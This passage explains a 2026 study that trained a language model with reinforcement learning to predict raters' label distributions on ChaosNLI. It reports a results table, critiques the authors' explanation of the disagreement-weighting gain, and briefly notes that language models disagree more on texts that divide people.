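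*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict the distribution of raters' labels. For each item, the model writes several answers, each giving a probability for every label. An answer earns a higher reward the closer its probabilities are to the raters' distribution, and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely. The data covered natural language inference and emotions, not preferences between responses.

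The results on ChaosNLI compare this method with the same kind of training on majority labels. The distance between the predicted and real distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Training | Distance from raters' distribution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority labels | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Rater distributions | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Rater distributions, with extra weight on divided items | 0.181 | 76.8% |

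Training on majority labels made the model more accurate but moved its predictions further from the raters' distribution than they were before training. Training on distributions improved both accuracy and the match to the raters' distribution. Wu and colleagues emphasise a 62% reduction in distance from that distribution compared with the majority-trained model. Compared with the untrained model, the reduction is 52%.

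Their explanation for the last row is doubtful. They multiply every reward for an item by a measure of how much its raters disagreed, which they say gives more influence to items that divided raters. But the training algorithm then subtracts the average reward of the answers to that item and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. The multiplier scales both the numerator and the denominator, so it almost completely cancels out. Only items whose raters all or nearly all agreed lose influence. The gain may therefore come from ignoring those items, or from chance differences between training runs.

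Comparing several language models could be a cheaper way to find divisive items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models label texts that people had also labelled, and the models disagreed much more on the texts that divided people. None of these studies tested whether this holds for preferences between chatbot responses, where most disagreements seem to be about length, format and taste.
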